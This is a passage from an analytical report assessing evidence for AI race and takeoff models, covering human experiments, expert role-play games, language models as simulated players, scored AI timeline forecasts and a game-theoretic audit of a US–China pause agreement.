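These results did not fit the original model, so the researchers revised it. The new version predicted clearer differences at low risk, and they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. That group played Unsafe 64.0% of the time and differed significantly from each of the others in simple tests.

This is the closest the study comes to a successful prediction, but the result is not robust. The simple tests treat all participants as independent, although partners influence each other. The share of participants from South Africa also varied, from 69% in the 10% group to 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant when the analysis accounts for pairs, sex, age, nationality and risk preference.

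### What the players reacted to

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in 2,888 individual decisions using logistic regression, which gives each possible influence a coefficient. A positive coefficient means Unsafe play is more likely, and zero means no association. The last column of the table shows what each coefficient means for a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe.

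| Before the choice | Coefficient | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 65% |
| The player was one step further ahead, and both had just played Safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 43% |
| The player's first move in the race was Unsafe | 0.217 (p between 0.05 and 0.1) | 55% |
| The player's own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | 45% |

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) refitted this equation to the published data and got coefficients within 0.002 of the originals. Fernández Domingos and Han are also on that team, so the refit confirms the calculation but is not an independent replication.

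The opponent's last move has the strongest association, though its size depends on the method. It is only 0.28 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. If two partners drift into playing Unsafe together, the main analysis treats the drift as a series of reactions, while the preregistered one attributes much of it to the pair. Because the players were strangers matched at random, partners who behaved alike had probably influenced each other somehow, but it is less certain that they copied each other move by move.

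The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, rests on weaker evidence. The −0.296 applies only after a round in which both players were Safe. For a player who has just been Unsafe, each further step ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. The summed coefficients are +0.17 if the opponent's last move was Safe and +0.21 if it was Unsafe. When the researchers estimate a single effect of position for all situations, it is 0.065, which is close to zero and opposite in sign to the title's claim.

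Players could still have a real fear of falling behind that these numbers don't show. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who favour Unsafe play whatever their position. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from this preference by giving a randomly chosen player a one-step head start.

Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict human moves from the previous moves, the gap, the risk and the round. Its balanced accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

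### The evolutionary model beside the players

The next table compares the players with the evolutionary model at its reference setting, where developers nearly always copy whoever earns more. The predictions come from Pham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the model.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe play in the model | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
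| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model's predictions are off by 44 percentage points on average, whereas predicting 50% every time would be off by about 9. The model's most dramatic result, the collapse of Unsafe play between 60% and 90%, does not appear in the data.

Fernández Domingos and Han match the results much more closely by changing the settings after seeing them. They raise the mutation rate to 5% and cut the strength of selection from 2 to 0.01. At that strength, a developer earning 5.4 that compares itself with one earning 59 keeps its strategy 37% of the time. The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, with somewhat more Unsafe play at 10% risk and little difference between 60% and 90%.

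We should not read much into this fit, because weakening selection would have improved it almost regardless of what the players were thinking. The model's two unconditional strategies are mirror images of each other, and so are its two conditional ones. Because of this symmetry, the model would predict 50% Unsafe play at every level of risk if payoffs had no influence. Weakening selection therefore moves the predictions from 99%, 98% and 2% towards 50%, which is close to the 56% to 64% of the time that people played Unsafe. The adjustment also had only three group figures to match.

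The experiment doesn't test imitation either. The participants played a single race and never saw how anyone outside it had done. "Very weak selection" may therefore describe people who were new to the game and had no one to learn from. A proper test would have participants play perhaps twenty races against changing opponents and show them another player's strategy and earnings after each one. The researchers could then estimate the strength of selection from how often people switched strategies, and use it to predict behaviour in a new version of the game before running it.

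### Does competitive pressure cause the risk-taking?

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, rather than only on individual risk. But every participant had a rival, and the leader always took the same prize, so the experiment did not test what people do under less pressure. The paper lists this among its limitations.

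Competition could explain why players react to an opponent's Unsafe move, but it isn't the only possible explanation. A player who isn't sure what to do may take a stranger's choice as a hint about which option is sensible, and might follow it even without a prize for coming first. Players answered a survey after the game about their reasoning and whether the opponent had influenced them, but the paper does not analyse the answers.

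The better evidence for the policy comes from older contest experiments cited in the paper. People in them often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they were unlikely to win, although the effect varied with the contest's details. To test the claim in the AI race game, researchers could randomly assign half the pairs to a version in which each player receives 50 whatever their position. Both versions would have to expose every player to the risk of disaster, since otherwise removing the winner would remove the risk too. If Unsafe play fell in the version without a winner, competitive pressure would be the likely cause. If players in that version still copied each other's moves, the copying would need an explanation other than competition.

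The finding about individual risk is also narrower than the policy advice. Raising an already high risk made no visible difference to these players, but a regulator who introduces liability for accidents may be starting from an individual risk close to zero, which the experiment did not include.

### From paid volunteers to companies and states

A player in this experiment decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake, and could harm nobody else. A company decides through managers, engineers and lawyers who may disagree, and it will face the same rivals and regulators again. These differences could push behaviour either way, so there is no good reason to expect companies to choose Unsafe 56% of the time. Large stakes and professional analysts might make a company act more like the calculating developers in the reference model, while staff who refuse to cut corners might make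 it more careful than any of the volunteers.

The habit of responding to a rival's last move is more likely to carry over, because similar strategies are common in experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But those players were also individuals deciding for themselves. A closer test would have people who approve product launches play in teams, with time to argue. Companies' testing schedules would show whether they respond to rivals at all, and interviews could help explain why.

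Expert exercises are another source of evidence. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they divide up their research effort and choose up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything and can be secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually helps determine whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In at least ten, most players worked in AI development or governance.

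The facilitators report that companies usually ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams regularly stole one another's research. Some signed agreements to hold back and then broke them in secret. Sometimes a government that was losing the race used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation usually required a government to step in.

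The race models above contain almost none of this. Their developers can't lie about safety, steal a rival's work or bargain, and every move is visible. The games are therefore useful for finding options that a model leaves out. If people who know the field keep thinking of secret defection, a treaty model that makes every violation visible needs a good justification.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often such things would happen. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the facilitators may have pushed the story in particular directions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which partly builds in the finding that governments fall behind. Many of the players came from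 groups already worried about AI risk.

Organisers could fix some of this fairly easily by randomly choosing which games include a way to verify agreements, recording each company's safety spending every turn, and having someone who didn't design the game judge the outcomes. The team already has material for one comparison, because it added a menu of AI policies to some games from 2023 and left those games out of the paper. If companies raced just as hard in those games, the paper's result would look less like a product of the original rules.

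### Language models in the players' seats

Experts are expensive and hard to schedule, so some researchers now use language models as the actors in their simulations. A language model can read a description of a company's position and reply with a decision and a reason, so it looks far more realistic than a rule that copies whoever earns more. Researchers still need to make the same comparisons with people, and to check that the model understands the game.

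Pham and colleagues started with that check. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, questions about Fernández Domingos and Han's race game and scored 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
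| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Someone who asked the model only about the rules would have concluded that it understood the game. In an actual race, the program keeps the score and reports it every round, so these errors don't make the recorded scores wrong. But a player that can't work out the result of a move isn't weighing speed against safety, whatever reason it gives. Larger and newer models probably find this arithmetic easy, but the study did not test them on the same questions, so it doesn't show which of its other players understood the game.

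Qwen's choices also changed with the wording. Pham and colleagues presented the game through several stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, Qwen behaved differently in six comparisons between a story and a plain abstract version, and the largest gap over whole races was 34 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, none of the same comparisons showed any difference. The letters alternated from one repetition to the next, so other differences between repetitions may explain part of the effect. The model also failed the comprehension test for these versions. Still, the payoffs were identical, and a result that depends on the choice of letter can't be a result about AI races. It would be worth running the same check with people, who saw the loaded words "SAFE" and "UNSAFE" on their screens.

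### Matching the average

The team then had seven newer models play the race against copies of themselves and compared them with the 340 people. The table shows three of the models. Its last column shows how much the opponent's last move contributed, as a share, to the predictions of programs trained to predict each group's moves.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% | Weight of the opponent's last move |
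|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes within about six points of people at every level of risk, but it hardly responded to its opponent, and its moves were difficult to predict from anything in the game. A modeller who checked only the rates could miss this and mistake it for a good stand-in. In a simulation of a rule that makes one company safer, people might follow that company's example, while GPT-5.4-nano probably wouldn't change its behaviour.

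Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its overall average of 33% implies that it mostly played Safe at 60% too. Above a risk of about 13%, players in this game do better if both play Safe, so Opus 5 did roughly what was best for itself and its copy together. It may have calculated this, or it may have become more cautious as the stated risk rose. Either way, its choices were closer to the solution of the game's equations than to the choices of the people in the experiment.

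The models also varied far less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns of play, and all eleven occurred among the human players. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. The comparison is a little unfair because 340 different people have more chances to show a rare pattern than one model playing 60 times from the same instructions. But many simulations do fill a whole population with copies of one model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses language models as some of the actors in a simulation of AI evaluation, cites reviews that describe the same tendency towards an "average persona".

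Modellers often try to restore variety by giving each actor a personality. In the race game, changing the instruction from the most cautious personality to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). A modeller can therefore get nearly any level of recklessness by editing a sentence, so the variety in the simulation reflects the modeller's choice of instructions.

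### What counts as validation

Few simulations of this kind get even this much checking. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 of them. In 15, the only validation was subjective, such as asking whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some researchers put that question to another language model. Another seven relied mainly on subjective judgment. None of the studies varied its settings enough to show which mattered. Most relied on a single run, although the same instructions can produce different behaviour each time.

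Larooij and Törnberg also found that the more rigorous studies often tested the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted to know how a change of algorithm would affect a social network compared the wording of simulated posts with that of real ones, although the effect depends much more on who reacts to whom, and when. Testing a simulated AI race by whether the companies' press releases sound realistic would be the same mistake.

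A test of whether simulated companies behave realistically can be weaker than it looks. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates insurance against AI failures, using a small language model to make the decisions of 300 companies. With insurance available, the share of companies using AI at the end rose from 75% to 84%, and bankruptcies fell from 13 to 4 in total across three pairs of runs. To support the claim that the companies behave realistically, the paper tests whether they have limited attention. It finds that they always considered exactly three of the four AI vendors and rejects the hypothesis that they considered all four. But the program never shows a company more than three vendors, so the test verifies the code and provides no evidence about attention in real companies.

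Yuan and colleagues tested their simulation more thoroughly than most. They varied the parameters, compared the language model with a version based on fixed rules, and checked the simulated market against known patterns, such as the S-shaped curve by which new technologies usually spread. Matching the S-curve is weak evidence, because many simple models produce one. None of the tests compared the simulated companies' decisions with those of real companies facing the same choice.

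Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. A modeller can defend a simulation by showing that it matches real behaviour in detail, or by keeping it simple enough that anyone can see why the result follows. Simulations with language models have rarely matched real behaviour that closely, and they lose the benefit of simplicity because nobody can fully trace why the model made a given choice. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) raises a similar concern, that the decision rule is hidden in the model's weights. Language models may also repeat events and ideas from their training data. A model that plays an AI company was probably trained on a good deal of writing about AI races, so its behaviour may echo the theories that the simulation is supposed to test.

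Simulated decision-makers may still be useful for exploration, which requires less proof. Pham and colleagues cite position papers arguing that such simulations are most defensible for pilot studies, unless they have been validated against the relevant population. A trial run with language models costs little and can expose confusing instructions before researchers pay 340 human participants. Larooij and Törnberg also see some promise in these simulated actors because they can respond to stories, institutions and written rules, which simulated developers in equation-based models cannot.

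Simulated decision-makers could be useful for finding loopholes in treaties. A language model playing a government might read a draft agreement and find a way around its limit on computing power, for instance by splitting one large training run among several companies. A lawyer could then confirm the loophole from the text, without trusting the simulation. If the same simulation showed 30% of governments using the loophole, confirming that figure would require evidence about how real governments behave, which the treaty's text doesn't provide.

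## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Experiments on decision-making test the parts of a model. If a model gives dates, people can also test it as a whole by comparing its forecasts with what happens. Race models rarely give dates, so this test applies mainly to takeoff models.

### What makes the test fair

A fair test needs a forecast with a date, so the forecaster can't keep asking for more time, and a scoring rule that doesn't change after the results come in. For a quantity, the rule might be the average size of the errors. For a yes-or-no event, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happened scores 0.04.

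A score means little without a simple benchmark to compare it with. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, so a forecaster who averages 0.30 has done worse than someone who knows nothing. For a growing quantity, the natural benchmark is to assume that the recent growth rate continues.

Agent-based models can forecast an economy about as well as standard models. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated the Austrian economy with millions of individual actors, using national accounts, census data and business records. They compared its forecasts of output, inflation and other totals with those of two standard kinds of model, over periods not used to fit any of the models. One kind, the vector autoregression, predicts each quantity from recent values of all of them. The other, which many central banks use, assumes that households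 and firms plan ahead. The simulation was competitive with both, and Poledna and colleagues describe it as the first agent-based model to achieve this.

The simulation's tie with the benchmarks means that the extra detail didn't make its forecasts less accurate, and the simulation also gives forecasts for separate industries. The tie doesn't prove that the simulated households behave like real ones. Poledna and colleagues had two advantages over anyone who models AI: a long series of regular data, and an economy that worked in much the same way during the test as before it.

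Fitting past data is a much weaker test than forecasting. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues point out that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. Von Foerster's curve is the takeoff equation with e equal to 1.

The hyperbola in the table has that end date and starts from the mid-1960 world population of 3.02 billion. The last column is the benchmark, which holds the curve's 1960 growth rate, about 1.5% a year, constant.

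| Year | Actual population (billions, UN estimates) | Hyperbola | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 31 | 7.5 |

Thirty years after publication, the hyperbolic population forecast was still more accurate than the constant-growth benchmark. It then failed completely, because birth rates had fallen and a larger population no longer led to faster growth. When the predicted date of the singularity passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive, close to the 8.2 billion that constant growth gives. A takeoff model could likewise forecast accurately for years and still be wrong about the part that matters most.

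### How its authors graded AI 2027

People use the name "AI 2027" for a scenario, the simulation behind it, and the authors' own forecasts. The scenario is a single detailed story in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The simulation gives a range of dates, which the authors combined with judgment to reach their own medians. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the simulation's output, which Lifland puts at December 2028. If no such coder exists in March 2027, that will count against the scenario but hardly at all against Lifland's median.

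Newspapers have mixed these up. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* treated 2027 as the old forecast and the early 2030s as the new one, but it also quoted a post by Kokotajlo that contradicts this: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to score than most writing about the future because it contains many dated predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace in February 2026 was about 65%, but individual results varied widely.

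| Indicator | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, against a run of the simulation that matches the story | 100% | 104% |
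| The same time horizon, against the faulty curve on the website | 100% | 66% |

AI scores on SWE-bench rose by 2.5 points, not the predicted 13. AI's time horizon grew either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on which of two published curves counts as the prediction.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly kept pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives 58–66%. The team prefers the second method because it considers computing power a less central sign of progress. This choice is reasonable, but the team made it after the results were in.

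In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. By then it had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up. The largest error was now in public attention to AI, which had not risen on the survey measure the team had chosen. That error counts against the scenario but is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

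The verbal predictions had mixed results. The team judged the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 section predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state direction and that the leading American company would become secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The team thinks neither had happened. But the scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of about seven months.

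The team stretches the scenario's timeline to match the measured pace. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, so at the measured pace it would last until mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

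This procedure can delay a takeoff but cannot rule one out. If events had moved at 10% of the predicted pace, the same division would still give a takeoff in 2042. The grade therefore measures how fast AI is moving through the scenario, on the assumption that the scenario ends in a takeoff.

A forecast's score can also change quickly with the choice of indicator. In August, AI's help with research was far behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

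### What moved the authors' medians

The group's forecasts for the Automated Coder are easier to follow than the scenario, because each one replaces the last.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model structure |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data, and judgment |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of setting the finish line, and judgment |

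The December model gave later dates than the AI 2027 model, largely because the AI Futures Project now expected less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The starting dates in the table come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which explains the April revision. METR had changed its set of tasks and tested new models, and the time horizon was growing faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

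A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. If the horizon starts at 90 minutes and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12 doublings. Cutting each doubling by 1.5 months saves 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. So about three-quarters of the effect came from a number that measurements inform, and the rest from an impression of one model. (The full model has other moving parts, and the actual median moved by about a year and a half.)

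In August the team combined the forecasts from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the result, but moved it one month earlier because of the 75% grade for AI 2027. Lifland again moved it later by hand. Their medians remained more than two years apart. Replying to readers on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the model's parameters was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

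In August the team also clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which earlier forecasts had left unclear. If governments slow AI down, graders won't be able to mark the new forecasts wrong for being too early. The milestone is also awkward to score, because no company has to choose between its programmers and its AI, or report which it would choose. Graders would need to agree on a substitute, such as the share of deployed code that no human worked on.

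The November update mainly concerns a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

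The biggest single cause was a new measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the December delay came from expecting little early help from AI, and the measurement conflicts with that expectation.

New evidence should move a forecast, so revisions in both directions aren't a sign of bad forecasting. But the medians have changed so often that, for many possible outcomes, a reader can find one that matches. A fair score would weight each forecast by how long it was current, instead of picking the latest or the one that happened to come closest.

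### Forecasters with simpler questions

AI Digest's survey for 2025 comes closer to a fair test, because its questions and closing date were fixed in advance. Epoch AI analysed answers from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
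| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

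On the five AI tests, the actual gain averaged about 115% of the forecast gain, ranging from 56% on SWE-bench to 174% on Cybench. This is only loosely comparable with AI 2027's 65%, because the indicators and starting dates differ. Both sets of forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench and the level of public concern. The survey's median forecast for revenue was much too low, while AI 2027's was nearly right. Part of the survey's error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, still gives only $19.2 billion.

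The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped that category. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but reporting only that the medians were on the right side of 50% for two of the three would have made the forecasts look better than they were.

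A more important result for takeoff models is that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do everything, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A year of good benchmark forecasts therefore gives little reason to trust one group's long-range dates over the other's.

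### Why past data barely test the feedback loop

A takeoff model can correctly forecast years of AI progress without providing any evidence for its central claim, that AI research done by AI speeds up further research. Thomas Kwa has said that backtesting the simpler METR model, which means running it from an earlier date to see whether it reproduces what followed, is probably not feasible because so little research was automated before 2025.

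Under the central settings of Kwa's equation, if AI did 10% of the research tasks in 2024, software would have improved (1/0.9)^0.21 times as fast as without AI, or about 2% faster. Measured time horizons can be off by a factor of two, so they can't reveal a 2% effect. A model in which AI speeds up its own development would therefore get almost the same score as a model without that feedback loop.

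These scores test the rest of the approach, including whether capability follows computing power and whether trends in test results last. Good scores are a reason to take a forecast of the next year's benchmarks seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the development work.

### What changed in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers a period when the loop could have had a visible effect. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

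Other ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than others do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

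If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. With its central settings, Kwa's model produces that speed-up only when AI does at least 92% of research tasks, a share the model doesn't reach until 2029. Even the lower estimate of 1.4 would require about 73%. So either METR's figure is too high, or research responds more strongly to automation than the model assumes, or automation has gone further than the model projects. Data from before 2025 could not have revealed this conflict between a takeoff model and measurements of the loop itself.

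The AI Futures Model does badly here too. Its most aggressive version gave such a speed-up a chance of less than 4%, so if the overall pace really is 1.7 times the old one, its Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. But the team singled out this quantity because the result was surprising, and a model with dozens of outputs will miss badly on a few. METR also wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one, which would make the miss much smaller.

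Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is a guess by people who saw that evidence, so it is closer to an elicited value than a measured one.

The result suggests that AI now makes research faster, but an explosion also requires the resulting improvements to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the result doesn't show. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which mildly supports the models that predict an explosion. But a company could get a large one-time gain from coding agents and then continue at a steady, faster pace.

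In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace, with AI as a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The evidence so far supports the claim that Anthropic has crossed the threshold much better than it supports the assumption that the acceleration compounds.

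Forecasters could test that condition by publishing rival predictions in advance. In August the AI Futures Project put the Epoch Capabilities Index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At a steady pace the index would reach 176 after a year, and if the pace gradually doubled over the year, it would reach about 183. The two predictions differ by only about 1.5 points after six months, so it is worth waiting the full year. The forecasts should also state how fast they expect computing power and research staff to grow, because a company that bought enough extra chips could reach 183 without the loop.

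## Judging a policy recommendation that rests on a model

Policy advice is harder to check than a predicted date, which forecasters can eventually compare with what happened. The advice compares two futures, one with a rule and one without it, and only one of them will happen. The evidence for this comparison usually comes from before the rule existed, when nobody had a reason to work around it.

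In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new rules. This is now called the Lucas critique. The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was often low when inflation was high. If a government relied on this pattern and tried to create jobs by letting prices rise faster, the extra jobs would disappear once workers and firms came to expect the higher inflation and built it into wages and prices.

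AI rules have the same problem. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. A takeoff model can estimate how far this would slow progress, using the past relationship between computing power and results. But a company could let an outside firm use the customers' share to generate training data, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases. It also assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. Past data can't supply that figure, because no company has worked under such a rule.

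*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a policy paper with no data of its own, suggests using simulations to discover how companies might react to a policy rather than to predict outcomes. This works only if the simulated companies have enough options, because a company that can choose only Safe or Unsafe can't find a loophole.

Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's goals and the available technology, and to work out their behaviour from that. Game-theoretic models partly do this, since their players respond to payoffs, which a rule can change. But these models still hold some behaviour fixed, and a reviewer should check whether the proposed rule would change it.

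### Five kinds of conclusion

How much has to be right depends on what someone concludes from the model. The table starts with the least demanding kind of conclusion.

| Conclusion | What has to be right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | The logic of one coherent case | Imitation can spread unsafe work that leaves every developer worse off |
| A change has a certain direction of effect | The mechanism also has to outweigh whatever works against it | Publishing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous |
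| One policy is better than another | The relative size of both effects, and what each policy costs | Rewards for safe developers do better than penalties for unsafe ones |
| A policy helps only beyond a threshold | The equations, the inputs to the threshold, and which side of it the world is on | Safety rules help only if the risk of disaster is above 33% |
| A number or a date | Everything above, plus everything the model leaves out | A pause can last 18.9 months |

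The order isn't strict. A threshold that depends on one measurable quantity may be safer to use than a ranking of two policies that work in quite different ways. The kind of conclusion also has to suit the decision. Showing that a treaty could weaken over time is enough to argue for a review clause, but setting the review date requires a numerical estimate.

### An audit of the 18.9-month pause

Gan's model of a pause agreement is a good one to audit in full because it contains all five kinds of conclusion and lists its inputs. It concerns Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI from 2035 to 2040.

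In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same. If the follower then secretly resumes, the leader's discoveries help less as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the rest through its own research. Both countries keep installing computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes that this doubles each country's research capacity every year. After two years the follower has four times its starting capacity, which is why its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

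The rest is a game between two governments. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 in an open race. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other side restarts and both are back in an open race. A government that breaks out therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2q, where q is its chance of being caught in time. This falls to 2.5, the payoff for complying, when q is about 32%.

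Let m be the monthly rate at which inspections would expose a breakout, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. In the model's units, monitoring costs each government 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable response time is then

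w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time drops below this at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the shortest workable response time is 3.45 months, and the agreement holds through month 31.8. A breakout started then could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the governments need 13.79 months but have only 12 on the first day, so the agreement can't begin.

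This arithmetic also shows how little "deterrence" means here. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both governments paid the most they were willing to pay, inspectors would catch a first-day breakout in time in only 49% of cases. Raising that to 90% would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring.

### Where the inputs come from

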